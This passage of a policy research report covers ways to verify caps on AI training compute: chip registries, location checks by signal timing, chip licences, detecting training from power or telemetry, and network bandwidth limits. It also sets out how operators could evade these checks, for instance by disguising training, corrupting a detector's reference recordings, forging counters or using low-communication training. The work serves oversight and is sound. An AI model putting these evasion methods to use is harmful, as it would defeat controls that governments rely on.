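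A state that expected a treaty could also stockpile chips beforehand. Stored chips use no electricity and give off no heat, so satellites and power records wouldn't reveal them, though other records and informants might. *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for shipment to mainland China.

### Checking a chip's location from a distance

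A registry records where a chip should be, and somebody has to check that it is there. The leading method for checking remotely is to time a signal. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its secret key and sends it back, and the server measures how long the exchange took. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away. A smuggler can make the chip seem farther from the server by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem nearer.

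In *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Brass and Aarne conclude that this method is much less precise than satellite navigation but much harder to fake. According to Ansari, they estimate that it would take several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. CSET more recently judged the cost of location checks to be "feasible but non-trivial."

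CSET compared five kinds of check and found that only signal timing and physical inspections were good enough. Its researchers simulated more than ten million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing, according to Tavenner. They still recommend inspections for following up leads, because signal timing has serious limitations. A chip that doesn't respond may be broken, switched off, in a warehouse or in a secret data centre, and signal timing can't show which.

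Signal timing is more useful for enforcing export controls than for verifying a cap. Export officials mainly need to know whether a chip has left the country it was sold to, while a verifier of a cap needs to know whether it has left the building. Even a reply within one millisecond only shows that the chip is within 150 kilometres of the server, so the verifier would need a timing server inside each declared data centre, or inspectors to count the chips.

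Nvidia already offers software that could support such checks. Data centre operators use its Fleet Intelligence service to monitor their chips. The service runs on the H100's generation and the two after it, but only the two newer generations get a cryptographic check that a chip is genuine and unaltered. TechInformed relays a Reuters report that Nvidia would add a feature that uses signal timing to estimate a chip's location, starting with its Blackwell chips because they have stronger security, and was exploring options for older ones. Some existing chips could therefore get a location check through a software update, though with weaker protection against tampering. But the service is optional, as Nvidia emphasised when it announced the software in December 2025, so an evader would not install it.

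### Licences and meters inside the chip

Location checks can show that a chip is missing, but requiring an operating licence could also stop it from working. The chip would run at full speed only while it held a digitally signed licence, valid for a limited time or number of operations. In one design that Ansari describes, a chip whose licence has expired drops to 1% of its normal performance. Intel already sells processors with features that customers unlock in a similar way. A more radical design spreads thousands of security circuits over the chip. Each circuit checks the licence and shuts down its part of the chip if the licence has expired. Ten thousand of these circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100.

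Licences would be particularly useful against slow cheating. If they lasted 30 days, a thief with 40 stolen H100s would get only 4 × 10^22 FLOP, instead of reaching 10^24 in two years. Reaching 10^24 FLOP before the licences ran out would take about 960 chips, which would be much harder to steal unnoticed. This assumes that the thief can't forge a renewal or disable the check.

A related proposal is to have each chip count its own operations. The H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and power, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) can access them. A safer version would put a separate processor in a sealed enclosure with the AI chip. This processor could monitor all the data going in and out, and erase its secret keys if somebody opened the enclosure. It could also keep evidence for later inspections, such as saved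 snapshots of the model in training.

Ansari's 2026 survey rates 20 hardware measures as deployable now, near-term, needing research and development, or speculative. The table lists those relevant to tracking and licensing.

| Measure | What exists now | Adding it to chips already sold | Ansari's rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Registry | Serial numbers, and secret keys in some chips | Possible if owners declare them | Near-term |
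| Location by signal timing | Optional Nvidia software | Possible by software on some chips, with weaker security | Near-term; tamper-resistant hardware version needs research |
| Counting operations on the chip | Fault-finding counters | Only in a form that is easy to tamper with | Needs research |
| Licences and off-switches | Secure start-up and signed firmware to build on | Firmware version perhaps; new circuits impossible | Needs research |
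| Joint approval of each large run by several governments | No prototype | Not in a secure form | Speculative |

Measures that need new circuits will take years to introduce. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure metering, which would then take four more years to become widespread. If they started in January 2027, most chips in use would have it by some point between mid-2032 and 2035. Until then, an evader could use older chips.

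Someone who owns a chip can also attack it physically. Ansari expects companies mostly to attack the software, while a state could open a chip in a laboratory and rewire its circuits. Ansari argues that this risk is tolerable because nobody could afford to alter thousands of chips this way, and because inspectors only need the tampering to leave traces. This is convincing for a cap of 10^27 FLOP, which takes 40,000 H100s two years to reach, but much less so for a cap of 10^24, which 40 could reach in the same time. A state might well be willing to alter 40 chips by hand, and inspectors can't look for traces on chips they don't know about.

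Off-switches may face even stronger political opposition. Whoever issues the licences can shut down other countries' data centres, and today the issuer would mostly be the United States. Some designers would therefore require approval from a majority of a group of governments, or from all of them, but nobody has worked out such a system in detail.

### What chip smuggling shows

The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, which provides the best available evidence of how well governments can control where chips go. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If each was about as fast as an H100, they would amount to around 2% of the world's stock. They would also equal 40% of Epoch AI's figure for Chinese companies' stock, which excludes smuggled chips.

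The estimate is very uncertain. The more than ten smuggling schemes that prosecutors and journalists have exposed set a minimum, and researchers have to guess how many more there were. Jacob Feldgoise, a CSET researcher, told Tavenner that the total changes greatly depending on whether 50% or 90% of the smuggling has gone undetected. The older judgement Ansari quotes, that diversion was "relatively small and insignificant", may be fair for the chip trade as a whole, but 450,000 chips are more than eleven times the number needed to reach 10^27 FLOP in two years.

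One large case involves servers from Super Micro, an American manufacturer. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people linked to the company with conspiring to send about $2.5 billion worth of AI technology to China, in a scheme that began around October 2023 (China Economic Review, *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China*, 2026). One of them, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October. Super Micro's co-founder Wally Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026), and his trial has been moved to March 2027, according to Patel.

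AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company in six months. At that price, $2.5 billion would buy very roughly 67,000 chips. The alleged Super Micro scheme began almost two and a half years before the charges, longer than the two years an evader might spend on a training run. Investigators may have known about the scheme earlier, but a verifier that took that long to act would often be too late.

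In some ways, chips are harder to track under export controls than they would be under a treaty. American officials rely mostly on licences, tips and occasional checks abroad, and a researcher quoted in AI Frontiers says they have no reliable way of knowing where chips go after the first export. Officials have put hidden tracking devices in selected high-risk shipments, according to a Reuters report cited in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). Smugglers could also sell into a country whose government hadn't agreed to the rules, whereas under a treaty that included China, Chinese police would be expected to help stop them. The smuggling record is therefore strong evidence that paperwork and occasional checks let chips through, but weaker evidence about a system that follows every chip from the factory.

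Congress may soon require something closer to that. The Chip Security Act would require exporters to secure advanced chips with a way to verify that nobody has diverted them. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the annual defence bill now includes the act and two other bills restricting exports of chips and chipmaking machines. Bloomberg also reported that Congress was on track to pass the new controls within days. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reports that both chambers still had to vote on the defence bill as of 9 December.

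The chip industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia hasn't confirmed this. Since Nvidia already offers monitoring software of this kind, cost and tampering seem to be more serious problems than basic feasibility.

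The version of the act that a House committee passed in March 2026 would be of limited use in enforcing a cap. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the text, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and lets it choose between methods such as signal timing and "periodic" inspections. Rehman objects that inspections must be random or at very short notice, because owners could otherwise move chips before the inspectors arrive. The quoted requirement also covers only chips exported to, or transferred within, foreign countries. An American lab that bought its chips domestically would have nothing to report, so a domestic cap would need its own registry.

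Knowing exactly where a chip is doesn't show who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which might be running services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. Crawford notes that some Chinese companies use advanced chips without ever taking delivery of them. Ansari notes that proposed American rules have sought to restrict cloud services that give barred buyers this kind of access. To account for remote use, a registry for a cap would need to list the main users of each cluster as well as its owner. Those entries would be hard to keep up to date, because a data centre can change tenants without moving any chips.

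## Telling training from other work inside a known data centre

A chip registry can show that 50,000 chips are in a declared building and who rents them, but not what they are computing, so an operator could try to disguise a forbidden training run as inference. Workload classification means inferring what kind of work a chip is doing from signals such as its power draw, activity counters or network traffic, without reading the operator's code or data. In four studies from 2026, detectors correctly classified undisguised work at least about 96% of the time and caught most disguised training. But three of the studies measured no more than eight chips at once, and the fourth simulated a data centre.

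### Why training shows up in the power supply

Training a model on a text takes about three times as much computation as processing it as input, and so roughly three times as much energy. Each training step also ends with a parameter update, which mostly moves numbers in and out of memory. The chip's power draw dips during each update, creating a repeating pattern that inference doesn't have.

The pattern should be stronger on a large cluster, because all the chips in a run pause at the same moment to exchange corrections. According to *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on data-centre power supplies, an H100's power draw falls by about 80% almost instantly when it pauses. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, cite grid-monitoring reports that link AI data centres to oscillations of about one cycle per second. Inference does not have this regular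 pattern, because a server keeps adding new requests and dropping finished ones.

A single reading of a chip's activity isn't enough to tell training from other work. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 configurations of non-training work on an H100. In 101 of them, the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic was in the same range as for training. Processing a long prompt looks especially similar, since it keeps the chip's arithmetic units as busy as training does. Detectors therefore track how the signals change over seconds or minutes.

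Scher and Thiergart describe two ways to build a detector. In the more common one, the verifier runs labelled examples of training and other work on its own chips, and a program called a classifier learns which features distinguish them. The verifier then uses the classifier on the operator's chips. This works only if those chips behave like the verifier's own and any attempts to disguise training resemble those in the examples.

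The alternative is to record the operator's chips doing permitted work and flag anything that looks different. The verifier needs no examples of training, and hidden work is harder to disguise because it has to look like the declared work specifically. But an alarm only means the chip did something undeclared, which could be a harmless physics simulation. The method also requires the operator to declare everything it runs.

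### Classifiers against disguised training

In June 2026 Rahman and Tajdari tested a classifier on nine readings that Nvidia's AI chips (GPUs) already provide, including power, temperature, clock speed and memory use. They took the readings once a second during 1,404 runs of 162 different workloads. The runs covered nine chip models, from a laptop chip to Nvidia's B200, with up to eight chips working together. From 30 seconds of readings, the classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. To check whether it would work on new hardware, they also tested it on each chip model after it had learned only from the other eight. Accuracy was 100% for eight of the nine models and above 99% for the other.

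They then played both sides for five rounds, inventing disguises for training and retraining the classifier to catch them. Once the classifier had seen examples of a disguise, it caught that disguise every time. Against kinds it hadn't seen, it caught 92% on average. The worst result was 43%, for a disguise that they had designed with full knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier. An inspectorate would therefore have good reason to keep its classifier secret and to update it often. (Rahman and Tajdari published theirs, so that other researchers could attack it.)

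Four of the disguises could also be detected from the power drawn by the rest of the computer, which was 180 to 230 watts, compared with 68 to 80 watts during ordinary work. The chip's own readings don't include that power, but a meter at the wall socket does.

### Who controls the sensor

All these results assume that nobody has tampered with the readings. This is reasonable when a cloud company monitors its customers, because the company controls the computer and a customer can't alter the counters. The June classifier could therefore already help with Seferis and Fist's scheme for catching split runs.

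Telling training from other work is much harder when the owner wants to deceive the inspector. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that whoever controls the host computer can reset, forge or suppress the counters on today's chips. Even the H100 has no sealed log. Rahman and Tajdari accept that their method would need tamper-resistant counters, signed readings and monitoring software that the owner can't replace. Such secure counters are still at the research stage.

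Monfared and colleagues tried to avoid relying on trusted readings. Their verifier sends a chip a puzzle that takes a known time to solve and measures how long the answer takes. A late answer suggests the chip is busy with something else. This method may show that a chip is in use, but it can't show whether the chip is training. The puzzles also use power and computing time.

A more promising solution is for the verifier to bring its own sensor. In September, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, reported clamping a coil around the power cables of an H200 chip to pick up the current's magnetic field. The operator can still change what the chip does, but it can't falsify the coil's readings without tampering with the coil. However, inspectors need physical access to the chips and probably a permanent presence on site.

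Gargiulo and Kulp recorded 930 five-second traces of 17 open language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier sorted the traces into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, including for models that weren't in its training data. The power dip during the parameter update was the clearest sign of training. The coil took about 10 million readings a second, but accuracy was still about 95% with 1/256 as many, so cheaper equipment might be good enough.

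Gargiulo and Kulp recorded another 680 traces of training under four disguises. They tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on examples of the other three. It caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time, but the fourth only 48% to 88% of the time. Adding a rule that checks for the dip raised this to 98% or more. But they designed the rule with that disguise in mind, so the higher figure is weak evidence of how well the method would catch disguises that nobody has thought of yet. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%, so a run that should take 30 days would take between six weeks and a little over three months.

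### A detector that knows only the permitted work

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same kind of coil, also on a single H200, to test the other type of detector. The recordings, published in November, total 23.4 hours. The declared work consisted of generating text, reading prompts and idling, all with one small model of 168 million parameters. A program learned what this work looks like in the recordings, without any examples of training, and scored each new five-second window by how unusual it was. It flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways.

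Kimpson also ran the detector continuously over recordings in which training sometimes alternated with declared inference. The detector raised an alarm when three out of five successive windows looked wrong. It caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, the shortest of which lasted about five seconds. The median delay was three seconds across 141 of the episodes. In the other 47, an alarm was already on when the training began.

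These figures look better than those from the two classifier studies, but the test was easier in one important way. Kimpson didn't include any disguise tuned to this detector, or the type of disguise that had worked best against both classifiers. Even so, the best-hidden run in the test only narrowly exceeded the alarm threshold.

Kimpson's recordings also cast some doubt on how well a classifier carries over to a new set-up. Kimpson rebuilt two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier from their data and applied them to the new recordings. The version that had learned from examples of disguised training flagged every window of prompt reading as training, while the version without those examples correctly labelled almost all the prompt reading as not training but completely missed the best-hidden training run. Differences in the two studies' measuring equipment may explain part of this,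 but an inspector wouldn't have known in advance which mistake to expect.

The reference recordings of permitted work are the weak point of Kimpson's method, because inspectors have to make them on the operator's chips. One part of the reference trains the detector to recognise permitted work, and the other sets how unusual a window must be to count as suspicious. If inspectors leave some declared work out of both parts, the detector raises false alarms so often that nobody would overlook the problem. With idling and prompt reading left out, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the time that the chip was idle.

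A corrupted reference can make the detector fail silently. If the operator trains a model while inspectors are recording the part of the reference that sets the threshold, the threshold rises and the detector stops flagging training. About 90 seconds of training in half an hour of recording was enough to hide the best-disguised run completely, and the detector still raised no alarms on declared work. An honest mistake can have the same effect. When the threshold recordings included idling but the other part of the reference didn't, the detector missed all 188 episodes, with no sign of a fault.

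Kimpson therefore wants inspectors to control the recording and spread it over several days. A reference made in about four minutes on one day flagged 29% of ordinary text generation from other days. Inspectors should also test the detector regularly with known training work. Undisguised training is too easy a test, since the detector with the corrupted threshold still caught more than 99% of it. Nuclear inspectors who check warheads against a template have a similar problem, because they must first establish that the template is a real warhead.

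A company that serves a few models from one site could plausibly declare everything it runs. This would be close to impossible for a cloud company with thousands of customers, so it would probably have to use a classifier, which might not detect training disguised in new ways.

### One meter for a whole building

Fitting sensors to every chip would be a large job. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta site that draws 150 megawatts and has about 83,000 GPUs, with 36 in each computing rack. Even one sensor per rack would mean about 2,300 sensors. The site has only 60 main switchboards, so a verifier would much prefer to put its meters there.

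Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated a meter of this kind in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (October 2026). They generated artificial power readings for a data centre from Ko and Zhu's model of training and looked for the beat of about one cycle per second. In real runs the beat speeds up and slows down, for instance when chips overheat or the network is congested, so they used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy that tracks a signal as its frequency changes. With five minutes of readings, the method caught at least 96% of undisguised runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter needs only two readings a second, each averaged over at most half a second.

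Only one of the eight types of disguise tested hid much training from this detector. The best version of that disguise hid 73% of the five-minute windows. But training runs last far longer than five minutes, and the detector caught 87% of the disguised runs when it combined the evidence from a whole day. Almost all of the remaining 13% would have escaped however long the verifier watched.

The chips run just as fast under the disguise, but each unit of compute contributes less to training. In a small experiment with a real model of 30 million parameters, disguised training needed 93% more compute to get the same result. That much extra compute would be a heavy burden for a run of 10^27 FLOP, but it may be acceptable to someone breaking a cap of 10^24 FLOP with chips they already own.

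The simulation also leaves out large-scale energy storage, which operators may install simply to protect the grid, since sudden swings in a large data centre's demand can destabilise it. *EasyRider* proposes a power supply that sits in the rack and spreads changes that take milliseconds over thirty seconds or more. A beat of one cycle per second would then almost disappear from the readings of any meter on the grid side. Kimpson and colleagues suggest measuring between the storage and the chips instead, but if every rack at Meta's site had its own storage, the verifier would again need about 2,300 sensors.

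Real power lines are also messier than simulated ones. At Meta's site, the AI racks share their supply with storage, networking and cooling equipment. The racks' power supplies consistently overstate consumption, so staff correct the readings using sensors further up the line. A steady overstatement wouldn't hide a regular beat in the power draw, but it would distort measurements of total energy use.

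The size of the hidden run matters even more. In the simulation, the main training run took up 90% of the AI load by default and never less than 20%. A run on 960 H100s, enough for 10^24 FLOP in a month, would be about 1% of the load at a site with 100,000 chips. The simulation always included four training runs of about that size as background that the detector had to ignore. A meter on a whole building could therefore plausibly enforce a high cap, but enforcing a low cap would need sensors much closer to the chips.

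Large runs may be easier to detect than experiments on single chips suggest. On one A100, the beat of training changes the power draw by only about 0.4%, because a chip working alone never pauses to wait for others. Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6% of disguised training that used several chips, even when their classifier hadn't been trained on that disguise. But they used at most eight chips in a single computer, and nobody appears to have published a test with a verifier's own sensors on a production cluster.

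### False alarms at scale

Kimpson's detector raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work on one chip. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 alarms an hour, but with only one alarm to go on, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 300 to 60,000. The chip was idle when the alarm occurred. The detector raised no alarms during declared inference, but it monitored less than half an hour of it. Kimpson calculates that the false alarm rate during inference could still be as high as 6.3 an hour per chip, or 630,000 an hour across 100,000 chips.

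| Detector | False-alarm rate in the study | The same rate at a large site |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rahman and Tajdari, chip readings | 3.06% of 30-second windows | About 3,000 of 100,000 chips under suspicion at any moment |
| Kimpson, coil on one chip | One in 8.8 hours | About 11,000 an hour from 100,000 chips |
| Kimpson and colleagues, building meter, five minutes at a time | 1% of windows | About 7 an hour from 60 meters |
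| The same meter, evidence combined over a day | 0.1% of days | About one every two or three weeks from 60 meters |

Combining evidence over time can make the number of alarms manageable, as the last two rows show, and so can combining it across machines. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags, at random, 3% of chips that aren't training. In a group of 1,000 such chips, it would flag about 30 at any moment, and almost never more than 60. If all 1,000 were training under the best disguise in the June study, it would flag about 430. A verifier that sent inspectors only when at least 100 chips in a group were flagged would have hardly any false alarms and would still catch the run.

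This calculation depends on the errors being random, and many won't be. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of the reference, the detector flagged all of it. If an operator switched 10,000 chips to a new model that the reference didn't cover, the alarms could all go off together, as they would for a real training run. Kimpson and colleagues found the same problem when they simulated five loads that trained no model, including inference requests arriving at regular intervals and a chip's own power controller. Their detectors classified each as training at least 97% of the time. More data doesn't help with errors like these. The verifier could keep a list of known harmless patterns for each site, but an operator who knew the list could exploit it.

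The number of false alarms at a real site may therefore depend mainly on how often the operator changes what it runs. Inspectors would need advance notice of each change, or a quick way to find out what caused an alarm, such as re-running part of the declared work. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which starts an inquiry but doesn't by itself prove a violation.

Small runs offer much less evidence to combine. The 40 H100s needed to break a 10^24 cap in two years would be lost among the 3,000 chips that the June classifier would wrongly flag at any moment. The verifier could look for chips that stay flagged for weeks, but a chip that does the same unusual, legal job every day would also stay flagged.

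### From spotting training to measuring it

Even a perfect classifier would show only that a chip was being used for training. All the proposed caps allow some training, so the verifier also has to know how much computation went into each model. The number of training chips and the hours they ran, like a cloud provider's billing records, give an upper limit on that amount but can't show whether the chips trained one model or many. A shared rhythm in the chips' activity, or traffic between them, might show which ones were working together.

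Power draw looks like a natural way to measure the amount of computation, since every operation uses energy. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes checking that an operator's declared work adds up to the total computation estimated from power meters. Mauricio Baker, one of its authors, later helped to test how well this would work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, start from a simple sum:

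total energy = declared operations × energy per declared operation + hidden operations × energy per hidden operation + overhead

The meter measures only total energy use, and the energy per operation varies widely. On an A100, it varied 13.5-fold with the number format and almost twofold with the values of the numbers being multiplied. A job with no hidden work can therefore use as much energy as a job that includes hidden work but uses less energy per operation.

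Even if the verifier has a perfect meter and knows the number format of the declared work, a declared operation could use between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). A hidden operation might use as little as 0.51. In the worst case, the declared work takes up 42% of the chip's capacity and the verifier can't rule out hidden operations equal to another 116%. The total can exceed 100% because the hidden work may use a faster number format.

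The 116% figure is an upper limit that assumes the operator has every advantage. It falls to 66% if the hidden work has to use the 16-bit format that is usual for training. In a test on an A100, Kimpson and colleagues hid 41%, using filler operations in place of real training.

The ceiling falls much further, to 5.9%, if the verifier re-runs the declared work on its own chips and knows the clock speed of the operator's chips. The verifier must also be able to assume that the hidden work resembles the language-model computations in the study and that the chips stay warmed up. But no available method can reliably check the clock speed, and re-running the work barely lowers the ceiling if the verifier doesn't know that speed.

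At a large site, 5.9% is a lot of computing power. If the same percentage applied to 100,000 H100s, the hidden capacity could do 10^24 FLOP in two days and 10^26 in under seven months, though 10^27 would take more than five years. This is a rough illustration, because the measurements come from individual A100s and Kimpson and colleagues don't offer a version of their formula for whole data centres. It suggests that power meters could help enforce a cap of 10^27 FLOP at a large site but would be unlikely to rule out a breach of a 10^24 cap.

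Wide counting rules cause a separate difficulty because they count some inference towards the cap, such as generating synthetic data. A good classifier will correctly label this work as inference, so a verifier would have to find out where the output of the inference chips went, which no sensor on the power supply can show. The four studies tested ordinary training and fine-tuning, which are the easiest to tell from inference. Ansari warns that training and inference may become harder to separate as they converge.

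## Limiting the network so that large training cannot run

A verifier could cap how fast groups of chips can exchange data, so that they can't train a large model in any reasonable time, whatever software the operator runs. Workload classification, by contrast, is meant to show that the chips aren't training. Making training look like inference on a power meter doesn't help an evader get around an interconnect limit, because the run still has to send its data over the same slow links.

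Scher and Thiergart, who worked out the idea in detail in 2024, wanted the limit to make large training about a hundred times slower. Such training would still be possible, but they thought the slowdown would be a strong deterrent. Inspectors could check the cables and switches without seeing the operator's code, data or models.

### Why training needs a faster network

A large site runs many copies of a model, each on its own group of chips. In ordinary training, the copies exchange their corrections, called gradients, after every step, and each exchange is about as large as the model. In inference, the copies don't need to exchange anything. Each receives a user's question and sends back an answer, and both are usually short.

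Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate the difference for a model with 671 billion parameters, the size of DeepSeek-R1. At two bytes each, the gradients take up 1.34 terabytes, and each group of chips has to send and receive that amount at every step. If a step takes ten seconds:

training traffic ≈ 2 × 1.34 × 10^12 bytes ÷ 10 seconds ≈ 2.7 × 10^11 bytes per second

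For inference, they assume that each chip handles 10,000 tokens per second, which is near the top of what current hardware achieves, and that each token takes two bytes. For a group of 72 chips:

inference traffic ≈ 72 × 10,000 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.4 × 10^6 bytes per second

These results round to 10^11 and 10^6, so training needs about 100,000 times as much traffic. Both figures are rough, but even if each were wrong by a factor of ten, the gap would still be at least a thousandfold.

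Scher and Thiergart found an even larger gap for Llama 3.1-405B. A group of 128 H100s would need about 131 gigabytes per second in each direction for training and at most 85 kilobytes per second for inference, a ratio of 1.5 million. Their ratio is larger mainly because their figures imply slower inference, at about 300 tokens per second per chip, some thirty times fewer than Sarbakysh and Moskvin assume. As chips and software get faster at inference, verifiers will have to raise the limit or apply it to smaller groups.

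*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* compares such estimates with actual use. Google had roughly 3 million H100-equivalents in late 2025 and processed 480 trillion tokens a month. If a server rack holds the equivalent of 100 H100s, that is about 6,000 tokens, or very roughly 20 kilobytes, per second per rack. The essay suggests a limit of 100 kilobytes per second. But Google's average includes chips that were training or idle, so a busy inference rack would need more.

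### A test on four chips

Sarbakysh and Moskvin published the first full prototype of the mechanism in July 2026. Aaron Scher, who co-wrote both the 2024 proposal and the draft treaty, supervised the project. The two researchers rented two machines, each with two A100 chips, joined by an ordinary 100-gigabit link. They used software on each machine to record the traffic while training two small language models and then, separately, while generating text, images and video.

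| | Sarbakysh and Moskvin, measured | Scher and Thiergart, calculated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips in each group | 2 A100s | 128 H100s |
| Ordinary training | 2–3 GB/s | 131 GB/s |
| Low-communication training | Spikes of 150–200 MB/s | 13 MB/s on average |
| Generating text | About 10 kB/s | At most 85 kB/s |
| Generating images | Up to 700 kB/s | Not calculated |
| Proposed limit | 1 MB/s | 125 kB/s |

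Training that normally sends data at 2 gigabytes per second would take about 2,000 times as long under a limit of 1 megabyte per second. Generating video needed less traffic than generating images, because the chips spend so long computing each clip. This is reassuring, since Scher and Thiergart had worried that a limit might rule out both.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin also tried DiLoCo, the method in which sites train separately and only occasionally combine their results. With one exchange every 500 steps, total traffic fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The monitoring software still detected the run easily, because each exchange was hundreds of times larger than anything sent during text generation. Spreading the traffic evenly over time wouldn't have hidden the run. If it took about as long as ordinary training, around an hour and a half, its traffic averaged about 20 megabytes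 per second, twenty times the proposed limit.

However, this was a basic version of DiLoCo. Scher and Thiergart's calculation assumes an evader who exchanges updates a hundred times less often and also compresses them a hundredfold, which gives the 13 megabytes per second in the table. Their own limit would slow such a run by a factor of about a hundred, but Sarbakysh and Moskvin's would slow it by a factor of only about thirteen. The looser limit may stop ordinary training while leaving a determined evader with a slow but usable network. Neither estimate includes the loss of quality when many copies train separately, which would slow the evader further.

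The stricter limit would interfere with legitimate work. Generating images on two chips needed more than five times as much traffic as Scher and Thiergart would allow a group of 128. Even the looser limit is below the 1.4 megabytes per second that Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate for 72 busy chips, although compressing the text would probably solve that. They suggest setting a separate limit for each site according to what it serves, but an operator would then have an incentive to claim that it needs to generate a lot of images.

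An evader could also divide the model's layers between groups of chips, so that the groups exchange intermediate results for each token instead of gradients. Scher and Thiergart calculate that a link of 125 kilobytes per second could then carry only 12.5 tokens per second. Even if better methods raised that rate a hundredfold, training would be about 2,000 times slower than Meta's training of Llama 3.1-405B.

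### Securing the limit

The prototype shows that ordinary training and inference produce very different traffic, but it would not stop an operator from lying about it. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their version "trivially spoofable" because the operator controls the machines that run the monitoring software. The software took readings only every 15 seconds and watched only the channels the experiment used. Their cluster was also tiny, and the connections inside each machine were much slower than those in a modern training cluster. They expect better hardware to give similar results, but nobody appears to have published a test on a production cluster.

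A secure version would need hardware that the operator can't secretly change. Scher and Thiergart propose network equipment with a physical switch between a slow and a fast setting, which inspectors could check with security cameras and random visits. Inspectors would also have to make sure the groups had no other way to communicate. A hidden radio link as fast as a good mobile phone connection might be enough for training, so Scher and Thiergart suggest enclosing each group in a metal cage that blocks radio signals.

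Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, has built a limiter of this general kind. According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, it uses a network card with its own processor to restrict the traffic of a single compute tray, one of the shelves in a server rack. Nvidia's *System Hardware & Components* lists network cards delivering 800 gigabits per second for each tray of its GB300 rack, which is 100,000 times the proposed limit of 1 megabyte per second.

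Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a larger pilot that records network traffic on a rack of Nvidia H200s so that a verifier can check it later. Amodo is also working on power analysis and on proving that an operator has erased a machine's memory. The start-up Lucid Computing runs a test site with racks of H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification methods. That team controls the test plan and publishes its failures as well as its successes, so its results should be better evidence about deliberate cheating than Sarbakysh and Moskvin's experiment. Perrigo's August 2026 report for TIME, *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, describes the people doing this work as a small group of engineers.

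A strict limit also makes models slow to load. Loading Llama 3.1-405B would take about 75 days at 125 kilobytes per second, and more than nine days at 1 megabyte per second. Scher and Thiergart would let operators switch to the fast setting occasionally, for example once every 48 hours. Sarbakysh and Moskvin mention a safer option. The operator first sends the model to a server that the verifier trusts, and the verifier lets it through at full speed only after checking that it is an approved model. Without that check, an operator could use the fast setting to load a model that it was secretly training elsewhere.

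The limit lasts only as long as the inspections do. An operator whose government leaves the agreement can reconnect the fast cables and resume training. Scher and Thiergart see this as partly an advantage, because countries may be more willing to accept a restriction they can reverse, for example if large training runs become safe. But the chips would still be in place, so other countries might have little time to respond.

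### What a single group of chips can train

An interconnect limit restricts traffic between groups of chips, but each group needs a fast network inside it to run large models. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that the limit doesn't prevent training that fits within one group. This is a serious gap if the cap is low. Scher and Thiergart suggest a group of 128 H100s. At 40% utilisation, one such group could reach 10^24 FLOP in about seven and a half months without sending gradients to another group, though it would need about six years to reach 10^25.

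To keep a group of chips below 10^24 FLOP over two years, a verifier would have to restrict it to fewer than 40 H100s. A group that size could still hold all of Llama 3.1-405B in its usual 16-bit format, which takes more than eight H100s, but inference would cost more than on a larger group. Scher and Thiergart expect significant efficiency gains from larger groups, up to perhaps 128 chips.

Slowing training a hundredfold may also not be enough at a very large site. If the limit worked as intended, 100,000 H100s would train no faster than 1,000 with normal connections. They would need about eight years to reach 10^26 FLOP, but only a month to reach 10^24. Interconnect limits are therefore much better suited to enforcing a high cap than to enforcing the one in the draft treaty.

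### Reinforcement learning needs less communication

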